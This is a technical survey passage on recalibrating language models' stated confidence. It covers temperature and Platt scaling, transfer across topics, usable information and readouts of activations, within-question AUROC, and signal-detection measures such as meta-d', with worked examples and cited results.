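The definition requires that the written number depend only on the estimate $u$ and rise whenever $u$ rises. Such a function $g$ has an inverse, so an evaluator with enough held-out answers can learn $g^{-1}$ and recover $u$. Tasche proves that calibrating a score can be less accurate than using all the available information, unless the score rises and falls with the true probability.

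Suppose $u$ is 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, each for a quarter of the answers. Overall accuracy is then 60%, and $u$ has a Brier score of 0.19. If the model multiplies the odds of being right by 9 before it writes its confidence, it writes about 79%, 90%, 95% and 99%, and its Brier score is 0.31. An evaluator who learns the accuracy at each of these four numbers can replace each number with that accuracy, which brings the Brier score back to 0.19.

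A distortion can change the order without losing any information. Suppose the model is most confident about popular misconceptions. It writes 99% for answers with a 30% chance of being correct, and 79%, 90% and 95% for those with chances of 50%, 70% and 90%. Each stated number still corresponds to a single chance, so an unrestricted correction again reaches 0.19. Isotonic regression can't map the highest stated number below the others, so it merges the top three at 63% and reaches only 0.237.

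A many-to-one map gives the same number to answers with different chances of being correct, as when a model rounds its confidence or always writes 100%. If the model writes 90% for the two lower chances and 99% for the two higher ones, the best correction replaces these numbers with 40% and 80%, which gives a score of 0.20. If it always writes 100%, the evaluator can only substitute the overall accuracy, and the score is 0.24. Rounding therefore does fairly little harm when the merged answers have similar chances.

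*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) audits models that choose among options from the caller and return a probability for each. One of them, Jev, rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers have a probability of exactly 1.00. Temperature scaling cannot change these values. On a Portuguese test set, 724 of the 728 answers at 1.00 were right, so the rounding hid little, but the returned probabilities do not distinguish the four wrong answers from the rest.

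The scale can also depend on the topic or the wording of the prompt. Suppose half the answers at each chance $u$ are about history and half are about chemistry. For history, the model writes $u$. For chemistry, it writes 70%, 90%, 97% and 99% when the chances are 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A stated 70% then means a 70% chance in history but a 30% chance in chemistry, so the best correction that ignores the topic changes it to 50%. This correction has an ECE of 0 overall but 0.10 within each topic, and its Brier score is 0.21. Using a separate correction for each topic lowers the Brier score to 0.19.

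Finally, the written number can contain noise. Suppose the model writes $u$ half the time and otherwise picks one of the four values at random. Answers marked 90% are then right 75% of the time, and answers marked 30% are right 45% of the time. The best correction moves every number halfway toward 60%, which gives a score of 0.2275. But if the noise is different on each attempt, the evaluator can ask the same question many times and average the numbers, and the score after correction approaches 0.19.

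Stated forecasts of future events appear to contain noise that averaging can reduce. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of events on two forecasting platforms, then measured how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. For Qwen3-32B, the AUROC was 0.661 for one forecast and 0.700 for the average of ten.

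| Distortion in the example | Brier score after the best order-keeping correction | After the best unrestricted correction | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.19 | 0.19 | Nothing needed |
| Order changed | 0.237 | 0.19 | Nothing needed |
| Two levels only | 0.20 | 0.20 | A finer measure of confidence |
| Always 100% | 0.24 | 0.24 | A different measure of confidence |
| Different scale for each topic | 0.21 | 0.21 | The topic (0.19) |
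| Noise | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | Many repeats (approaches 0.19) |

An evaluator can't tell which distortion occurred from the stated numbers and labels alone. The noisy model has accuracies of 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% at its four stated numbers, but a model with no noise and a poorer estimate could have the same accuracies. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs further data, such as repeated answers to the same questions or accuracies by topic.

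### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

The two most common corrections work on the log odds of the confidence, $\operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and convert the result back to a probability with $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a positive number $T$, the temperature:

$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 pulls confidence toward 50%, and one below 1 pushes it away. With $T = 2$, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective. The evaluator usually chooses the temperature with the best log score on held-out answers. Brom shows that this score is a convex function of $1/T$, so a search for the best temperature can't get stuck at a local optimum.

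Platt scaling, from 1999, has a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that temperature scaling is the special case of Platt scaling with no shift. Some versions of Platt scaling use the confidence itself instead of its log odds, including those in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) and in the work of Dai and colleagues. Platt scaling preserves the order of the confidence scores if the slope $a$ is positive. A negative fitted slope means that accuracy tended to fall as confidence rose.

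The shift matters when a model is overconfident about answers that are mostly wrong. In the monotone example above, Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -\ln 9$ recovers $u$ exactly. Temperature scaling cannot, because dividing positive log odds by $T$ leaves them positive, so every corrected confidence stays above 50%. The best temperature, about 4.3, reduces the lowest confidence from 79% to 58%, but only 30% of those answers are right. The resulting Brier score is 0.22, compared with 0.19 for Platt scaling.

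Shen turns this limitation into a bound. If every stated confidence is above 50% and accuracy is below 50%, then after any temperature scaling

$$\text{ECE} > \tfrac12 - \text{accuracy}$$

Shen tested the stated confidence of eleven small models on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). In eight of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, the fitted temperature reached the highest value allowed. Qwen2.5-0.5B was 22.4% accurate on TruthfulQA, so its bound was 0.276, and its actual ECE was 0.283. For Gemma3-1B on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. But that model's AUROC was only 0.516, so a user could have learned little from the corrected confidence beyond the model's overall accuracy.

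Platt scaling assumes a particular two-parameter curve, while isotonic regression can fit any non-decreasing step function, which helps if the true curve has a different shape. For stated forecasts from Qwen3-8B, Dai and colleagues got an ECE of 0.054 with isotonic regression and 0.094 with their version of Platt scaling. But isotonic regression merges confidence levels. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20.2 levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, while Platt scaling kept every level. Having fewer levels leaves an operator fewer thresholds to choose from.

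*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) notes that both methods need accuracy to rise at least roughly with confidence. The evaluator can check this on held-out answers before choosing a method.

### Temperature scaling over several options

When a model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$ to several options, temperature scaling adjusts all of them together:

$$\hat p_j = \frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i^{1/T}}$$

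Temperature scaling divides a language model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, by $T$. This keeps the options within each question in the same order, so the top answer stays the same. Descriptions of temperature scaling as "order-preserving" often mean only this. The method can still change how different questions rank by the model's confidence in its top answer.

Suppose a model answers two questions with three options each. It gives the options probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 on question 1 and 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26 on question 2, so its top answer to question 1 has the higher confidence. With $T = 0.5$, each probability is squared and divided by the sum of the squares for that question. The order then reverses, with a confidence of about 0.51 for the top answer to question 1 and about 0.63 for question 2.

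The reason is easier to see if $r_j$ stands for the probability of rival option $j$ divided by that of the top option. The top answer's confidence after scaling is

$$\hat p_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j r_j^{1/T}}$$

Question 1 has one rival, whose ratio to the top answer is 0.98, which squaring lowers only to 0.96. Question 2 has two rivals with ratios of 0.54, and squaring reduces each to 0.29. When a question has only two options, the top confidence determines the single ratio, so squaring can't change how such questions rank by confidence.

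Raising the temperature can also change the order of inputs by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a pair of inputs with top confidences of 0.576 and 0.512, which become 0.411 and 0.428 at $T = 3$. It argues that such changes are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. But the order can stay reversed beyond such a temperature, so the argument doesn't establish how often reversals happen. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a toy example in which three images have one order at $T = 1$, another at 0.3 and a third at 3.

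An evaluator therefore can't assume that temperature scaling over several options leaves AUROC unchanged. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) makes the same point about any change in the scale of the logits.

### What no function of the stated number can add

A correction that sees only the stated number can't add information about which answers are right. The argument has three premises.

1. The correction is a function $h$ of the stated number $c$, so answers with the same number get the same corrected value.
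2. The evaluator fixes $h$ in advance, so it doesn't depend on whether the answer being scored is right.
3. The scoring rule is proper, so for a group of answers with accuracy $a(c)$, no single value has a lower expected penalty than $a(c)$.

By premises 1 and 2, a correction gives all answers with the same stated number the same corrected value and doesn't change their accuracy. By premise 3, the best corrected value is that accuracy. A correction can therefore reduce only the reliability term in the two-part form of the Brier score, and the average of $a(c)(1-a(c))$ remains. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the same result for every proper scoring rule.

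A strictly increasing correction also leaves AUROC unchanged. Shen proves this by showing that the answers above any threshold on the corrected scale are also the answers above some threshold on the original scale, so every combination of coverage and risk stays the same. A correction that reverses the order can raise AUROC, and for model C it would raise it from 0.1875 to 0.8125. Such a correction uses information already in the numbers, and it can't raise AUROC above what ordering the answers by $a(c)$ would give.

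Premise 2 fails if the evaluator fits and scores the correction on the same answers, which can make random confidence look informative. Premise 1 fails if the correction uses anything besides the stated number, such as the topic, the question or the probabilities of the other options. This is why temperature scaling over several options can change AUROC. The argument applies only to the stated number and doesn't rule out better information elsewhere in the model.

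Dai and colleagues trained a small language model, with 1 billion parameters, to produce a corrected probability from a forecasting question and another model's stated forecast. For forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and left AUROC at 0.723. The small model raised AUROC to 0.742.

This gain doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 knew more than it stated, because the small model can contribute knowledge of its own. In a separate test, the small model reached an AUROC of 0.650 from the question alone. Its training data also included forecasts by people, and its AUROC was 0.732 without them.

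### Forecasts too close to 50%

The same corrections can also fix underconfidence by making forecasts more extreme. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages ten forecasts by a language model with access to a search engine. The averages were too close to 50%. Platt scaling with a slope of $\sqrt3$ and no shift turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%, and it improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

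Averaging may be part of the cause. If two forecasters have different evidence and each says 80%, the combined evidence may justify more than 80%, but the average is still 80%. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. Human forecasts had a similar fault. The best slope was 1.72 for a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records, and 2.27 for the AI system.

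This correction never moves a forecast across 50%, so it worsens every forecast that was already on the wrong side. Whether it helps on average depends on how often the events happen. A slope of $\sqrt3$ turns 70% into 81%, which improves the expected Brier score only if the true frequency is above about 76%, the midpoint of the two forecasts.

Other forecasting systems don't meet that condition. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same slope worsened another system's Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The single forecasts that Dai and colleagues collected were overconfident and needed the opposite correction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models gave less extreme probabilities than prediction markets did, even with the market prices in the prompt. That comparison covers only outcomes that happened, so it can't show whether the less extreme probabilities were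 justified.

### Transfer to other topics and groups

A correction helps on new questions only if the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Shen found that this relation changed greatly between two sets of multiple-choice questions. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC-Challenge and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. These temperatures would leave a stated confidence of 95% at 95% on ARC-Challenge but lower it to 58% on TruthfulQA.

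The models' stated confidence hardly varied. Its median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both question sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. A correction fitted to such a model mostly reflects its accuracy on the questions used for fitting, and that accuracy doesn't carry over to harder questions. Across the 14 combinations of model and question set that temperature scaling could handle, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature, 0.155 with one temperature per question set, and 0.072 with a separate temperature for each model on each set.

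Shen also chose confidence thresholds on ARC-Challenge that should have kept errors below 20%, and applied them to TruthfulQA. Gemma3-12B's error rate exceeded that limit by 12.6 percentage points. Using a separate temperature for each dataset reduced the excess to 0.9 points, though the model then answered only 35% of the questions. The same correction left Llama3.1-8B's excess almost unchanged, at 29.9 points compared with 29.6 before. It helped only Gemma, whose confidence carried some information about which answers were correct. Gemma's AUROC on TruthfulQA was 0.640, compared with 0.519 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance.

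Corrections for forecasts can also work less well on questions from a different source. *AIA Forecaster* reports that correction improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1071 when the slope came from the same benchmark, but only to 0.1104 when it came from another. Dai and colleagues had worse results when they applied corrections from two forecasting platforms to a third, Kalshi. Platt scaling raised the ECE of Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, and isotonic regression raised it to 0.141. Their small model, which also reads the question, lowered the ECE to 0.059.

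Even within one test set, an overall correction can leave large errors in particular groups. Brom tested how well models recognize what a user is asking for. On Portuguese requests, a temperature of 1.77 lowered the overall ECE of one checkpoint of the open model Laya from 0.110 to 0.045. But ECE was 0.312 for requests about dates and times, and the median across scenarios was 0.142.

Part of that difference comes from small group sizes. If a bin contains three answers at 70% confidence, each with exactly a 70% chance of being right, the average gap between confidence and measured accuracy is still 0.21. Brom acknowledges this bias, having used 15 bins and included scenarios with as few as 30 answers. The 0.312 figure is a good reason to check groups separately, but it probably overstates the group's miscalibration.

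Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires confidence to match accuracy in every group $G$ and every confidence bin $b$, up to a tolerance $\kappa$:

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[Z - C \mid G,\ C \in b]\,\bigr| \le \kappa$$

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) starts with groups chosen in advance and adds more to reduce squared error. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) instead clusters similar code-revision tasks and fits a separate Platt correction to each cluster.

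Smaller groups make each correction less certain. With 50 answers and 60% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a compromise for questions from nine sources. All sources share a slope and a shift, and each source $s$ has an extra shift $\delta_s$:

$$\hat c = \sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c) + b + \delta_s\bigr)$$

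The fitting procedure penalizes large values of $\delta_s$, so a source gets its own correction only to the extent that its data support one. The evaluation may overstate how well this method works, because the fitting data could still include forecasts about the same question from other dates.

A correction can also take the model's internal activations as input. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network trained to predict a temperature for each token from those activations. The network was fitted on general instructions and tested on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Kadavath and colleagues had largely repaired another RLHF model's calibration with a single temperature, but for Llama-2-7b-Chat a single temperature lowered ECE only from 0.298 to 0.270. The per-token temperatures lowered ECE to 0.125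 and the Brier score from 0.313 to 0.227.

The activations helped the correction transfer to MMLU, but these scores don't show that the activations added information about which answers were right. The bound from ECE and the Brier score implies that the best correction of the original confidence alone would have had a Brier score of at most $0.313 - 0.298^2 = 0.224$, slightly better than the adaptive method's. Finding that correction would have required labeled MMLU answers, which the adaptive method didn't use.

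*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests three reasons why a temperature fitted in one domain fails in another. A single number may be too simple, the fit may depend too much on the data used, and a model with fixed parameters may have no temperature that works in every domain. The paper's method therefore retrains the model, with a separate temperature and shift for each token. Unlike a correction made afterwards to the confidence values, retraining can also change the answers.

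## When a failure to separate right from wrong answers means ignorance

Even when no correction of a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, the model may still contain information that would separate them. Once an evaluator has decided which ways of reading information out of the model are allowed, the chain rule for the Brier score distinguishes this case from real ignorance.

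### The stated number, the activations and the answer key

A readout is any rule that turns a model's stated number and its activations (the numbers the network computes while it reads the question and writes the answer) into a probability that the answer is right. Let $V$ be the set of readouts that the evaluator allows, including every correction that uses the stated number alone. If $B_C$ is the lowest Brier score that a correction of the stated number can reach, and $B_V$ the lowest that any readout in $V$ can reach, then

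$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{(\text{Brier} - B_C)}_{\text{wrong scale}} + \underbrace{(B_C - B_V)}_{\text{readout failure}} + \underbrace{B_V}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The wrong-scale term is the reliability term. The readout-failure term measures how much the model's activations improve predictions of whether its answer is right, beyond what its stated confidence provides. Only the answer key could remove the error that remains.

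A model is genuinely ignorant when $B_V = \bar a(1-\bar a)$, meaning that no allowed readout scores better than always giving the model's overall accuracy. The table applies the split to models A and B from the 1,000-question example. It assumes that model A's activations add no information beyond its stated confidence, and it gives two cases for model B, depending on whether a readout can recover the question's subject.

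| | Model A | Model B, subject readable | Model B, nothing readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.334 | 0.361 | 0.361 |
| Wrong scale | 0.184 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| Readout failure | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Remainder | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Score of a constant 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Only the last column shows genuine ignorance. Real models will usually have a remainder well above zero but below $\bar a(1-\bar a)$.

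*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a possible readout failure. The small models it tested gave at least 87% of their answers the highest possible confidence, yet the average confidence across models followed question difficulty, with a correlation of 0.50. This is weak evidence about any single model, because an average over several models can be more informative than any one of them.

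### Why the readout needs limits

Suppose a model answers "What is 37 × 43?" with 1,581. Its activations encode both factors and the answer it gave. A powerful enough readout could multiply the factors, get 1,591 and mark the answer as wrong, even if nothing in the model's own processing distinguished this answer from a correct one. For trivia, a large readout could learn the facts themselves from its training data. If we allowed any readout, $B_V$ would be zero for every question that has a definite answer and leaves a trace in the activations, so no model would ever count as ignorant. "What the model knows" therefore has a useful meaning only relative to a limited set of readouts.

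*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) presents a version of information theory that accounts for limited computing power. Its example is a set of intercepted, encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, the messages contain a lot of information about the sender's plans because unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they contain almost none for a reader without that power.

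The definition compares two log scores. Let $A$ stand for the activations and $Z$ for the correctness label, and let $f[A](Z)$ be the probability that readout $f$ gives to the label that turns out to be true. The best expected log score with the activations is

$$H_V(Z \mid A) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[A](Z)\bigr]$$

and $H_V(Z)$ is the best score without them. The usable information is the difference:

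$$I_V(A \to Z) = H_V(Z) - H_V(Z \mid A)$$

Usable information can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require the set of readouts $V$ to include some that ignore the activations. If $V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

Usable information can depend heavily on the choice of $V$. Suppose two activations are each $+1$ or $-1$, all four combinations are equally common, and the answer is right exactly when the signs agree. Neither activation alone is related to correctness, so a readout that takes a weighted sum of them does no better than always predicting a 50% chance that the answer is right. A readout that can multiply them is right every time. The usable information is therefore zero for the first kind of readout and one bit, the maximum, for the second. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*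 (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

Processing can also create usable information. Bröcker's result that processing a forecast cannot make it more informative assumes a user who can apply any correction. A user limited to simple readouts learns much more from an encrypted message after someone decrypts it. Similarly, a later layer of a network may make it easy to read whether an answer is correct, even if an earlier layer contained that information only in scrambled form.

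To detect readout failure, the evaluator needs to know what the activations add to the stated number. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes a suitable comparison between two trained readouts of the same kind. One receives the stated number, which is the baseline, and the activations. The other receives the stated number and a row of zeros in place of the activations. The difference between their log scores estimates the usable information that the activations add. An activation that only repeats the stated number adds nothing to this difference.

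The right choice of $V$ depends on the evaluator's purpose. An evaluator who wants to build an external monitor can allow any readout that is practical to train. If the question is whether the model could learn to state better confidence, the readouts shouldn't be much more powerful than the layers that produce the stated number. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimation error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples but grows with the complexity of $V$, so larger sets of readouts need more data. A measured value of zero therefore shows ignorance only relative to the readouts tried, and only as precisely as the sample allows.

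### When all questions are equally hard

Suppose every answer has a 60% chance of being right, regardless of the information available to a readout. An ideal forecaster assigns 60% confidence to each answer and has an AUROC of 0.5. By the definition, this is genuine ignorance about which answers are right. The forecaster's confidence is already as good as the available information allows, so training the confidence alone could not improve it.

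The same limit applies in milder form whenever difficulty varies little. Let $p$ and $p'$ be the true chances for two randomly drawn answers. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is $p(1-p')$, and the chance of the reverse is $p'(1-p)$. These differ by $p-p'$, so the answer with the higher chance is the right one more often, by $|p-p'|$. Averaging over pairs, and dividing by the chance $2\bar a(1-\bar a)$ that exactly one of the two is right, gives the AUROC of an ideal forecaster:

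$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{ideal}} = \frac12 + \frac{\mathbb{E}|p-p'|}{4\,\bar a(1-\bar a)}$$

If half the answers have a 55% chance of being correct and half a 65% chance, a perfect estimate of each answer's chance has an AUROC of 0.55. For the four chances used in the distortion examples (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%), the AUROC is 0.76. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so a perfect estimate could produce a typical published value.

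Such an AUROC is still a practical problem. In a simulation from the same work, an AUROC of 0.71 meant that reducing errors from 25% to 5% required discarding 52% of the right answers.

Evaluators can check whether difficulty varies by asking each question many times. If a model had the same 60% chance of answering each question correctly, the number of right answers in ten attempts would have a variance of 2.4 across questions. A much larger variance means that some questions are easier than others and a good forecaster could rank them.

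The choice of test questions can change a model's AUROC in the same way. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well a type of token-probability confidence ranked questions by how often a model got them right. Across five open models, the score was 0.740 on the AUROC scale. It fell to 0.666 when they removed the questions that a model always or never got right, even though the confidence values stayed the same.

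### Easy questions and good attempts

Suppose model B wrote 99% for every geography question and 90% for every chemistry question. It would get the same scores as model A, including the AUROC of 0.8125. Within each subject, however, its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence would be constant. If its activations held no further information about which answers were right, the model would be ignorant on a test of either subject alone, but not on a test that mixed the two. Anyone who calls a model ignorant therefore has to specify the set of questions.

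The narrowest possible set of answers is many attempts at one question. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten attempts at each. The model gets nine attempts right on the easier question, where its confidence is always 1, and one right on the harder question, where its confidence is always 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty attempts but 0.5 within each question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as a weighted average:

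$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are attempts at the same question. Any score that depends only on the question has a within-question AUROC of 0.5. Most test sets contain only one answer per question, so $\lambda$ is zero. The pooled AUROC then cannot measure whether confidence distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same question.

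Even with many attempts per question, most pairs come from different questions. They made up 99% of the pairs in Zhou and colleagues' data, which covered competition mathematics and graduate-level science. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, but the average within-question AUROC was 0.615, and it was only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models.

Bulut shows that a problem's difficulty alone can help separate right from wrong answers. For 192,315 solutions to mathematics problems by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a score based only on whether the model's other attempts at the same problem were right had an AUROC of 0.873. In a separate dataset, a probe had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem.

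*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more favorable result for stated confidence. It compared only attempts at questions with the same difficulty score, and the AUROC was still 0.74, averaged over nine benchmarks and four models. But questions with the same score can differ in topic, and one may be harder for the particular model. The 0.74 may therefore partly reflect differences between questions, which comparing attempts at a single question would rule out.

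The distinction matters in practice for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attempt simulated household tasks in a text environment called ALFWorld. At each step the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and about 20% of attempts did. Before any confidence training, the results for the first three steps of each attempt were as follows:

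| Comparison | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All successful steps with all failing steps | 0.689 | 0.640–0.733 |
| Between tasks, using each task's average confidence | 0.825 | 0.758–0.881 |
| Within the same task | 0.606 | 0.515–0.696 |

The between-task figure is higher than the pooled one partly because averaging removes noise from the individual confidence values. The within-task figure uses only the 20 of 128 tasks that had both successes and failures. A larger agent, based on Qwen2.5-14B, had almost the same between-task AUROC, 0.830, but its within-task AUROC was 0.456, with an interval that includes chance. Later confidence training mainly improved the ranking of tasks.

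Hathidara restricted the comparison to early steps because failing attempts run longer. Over all steps, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.817 against 0.740. In the first three steps, the step count predicted failure no better than chance.

An operator could use the untrained agent's confidence to decide which tasks to hand to a person. It would help much less in choosing between several attempts at the same task, or in deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again.

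### Rare successes and false beliefs

A model can know very few answers and still not be ignorant in the sense used here. Suppose it gets 50 of 1,000 questions right. It states high confidence for 60 answers, of which 40 are right, and low confidence for the other 940, of which 10 are right. Its accuracy is 5%, but its AUROC is 0.89, and the best correction of its confidence gives a Brier score of 0.023, compared with 0.048 for a constant forecast. A user who accepts only the 60 confident answers gets two thirds of them right.

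Hathidara's tests on WebShop, a simulated online store, may be a real case. The untrained agent succeeded in 0.9% of its attempts, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 when pooled across all steps. This estimate is fragile because so few attempts succeeded, and the pooling means it may partly reflect how long the attempts were.

A firmly held false belief is harder to classify. Suppose a model gives 200 answers with 99% confidence. It learned 180 of them correctly and 20 from a widespread error, and no allowed readout can distinguish the two groups. By the definition, the model is ignorant of which answers are wrong, even though it isn't guessing and would repeat the same 20 errors on every attempt. Recalibration can lower its confidence to 90%, but no threshold can remove the 20 errors without also removing the 180 correct answers.

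If a readout can detect a model's false beliefs, the failure to separate right from wrong answers counts as a readout failure rather than ignorance. For example, a readout might learn that the model's answers to questions about folklore are often wrong, even when the model's stated confidence in them is high. The useful signal would then point in the opposite direction to the stated confidence.

A model with a stable false belief gives consistent reports, so asking it in several ways doesn't solve the problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the reports with the facts. They asked models trivia questions, asked separately whether the model knew each answer, and then asked the questions again, allowing the reply "I don't know". They counted a question as a success only if both reports matched the correctness of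 the original answer. Before special training, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 35% of questions.

### Is confidence as good as task performance allows?

Psychologists have long had a related problem with human confidence. Someone who can barely see a faint light will also struggle to judge which of their reports about it are right. Psychologists' approach to this problem comes from signal detection theory, which treats a two-choice decision as a judgment based on noisy evidence.

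Suppose a model has to label sentences as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces one number, the evidence, and that the evidence follows a bell curve for each kind of sentence. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The evaluator calculates it from the hit rate (the share of positive sentences labeled positive) and the false-alarm rate (the share of negative sentences labeled positive):

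$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, $d'$ is $1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12$. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ the same, so sensitivity is separate from any preference for one answer.

An answer is more likely to be right when the evidence is far from the threshold, and an ideal observer bases its confidence on that distance. $d'$ therefore determines how well the observer can separate its own right answers from its wrong ones. With the threshold midway between the curves, its AUROC is about 0.66 when $d'$ is 1 and about 0.90 when $d'$ is 3. So an AUROC of 0.66 can be the best possible result on a hard task but a poor result on an easy one.

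Meta-$d'$ reverses this calculation. The evaluator finds the value of $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio:

$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains how to read the result. A value of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information behind the choice. A value below 1 means that it reflects only some of that information, and a value above 1 means that it also reflects information that did not drive the choice.

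In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied the method to three models on three two-choice tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others.

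| Model | Task | $d'$ | Meta-$d'$ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | Missing "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Missing "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
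| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | Missing "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Every M-ratio was reliably below 1, so all three models lost some of the information behind their choices before they stated a confidence. GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 between the first two tasks while its M-ratio barely changed, which suggests that the second task was harder and that GPT-5's confidence used the available information no less efficiently. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders. DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral on speech or writing.

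An M-ratio well below 1 points to readout failure, while a ratio near 1 with a low $d'$ fits ignorance. Neither is proof, because the calculation assumes bell curves with equal spread and measures only evidence that affected the model's choice. The activations may contain more. A good M-ratio also doesn't make confidence useful. On the missing-word task, the fitted curves imply a moderate M-ratio for Mistral, but it used essentially two of the five ratings, and its AUROC was only 0.55, so a user could learn little from them.

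### Questions without two choices

Meta-$d'$ needs a two-choice task, but most questions put to a language model are open-ended. An evaluator can work around this by treating right and wrong answers as the two kinds of stimulus and confidence as the response. But Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1 whatever the model. Servajean and Servajean also advise caution with open-ended questions, though they prefer meta-$d'$ wherever it applies.

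Park and colleagues avoid the ratio by applying the $d'$ formula to the model's reports about itself. A hit is when the model claims to know an answer and gets it right, and a false alarm is when it claims to know an answer but gets it wrong. On trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68. Five small open models scored between 0.04 and 0.64.

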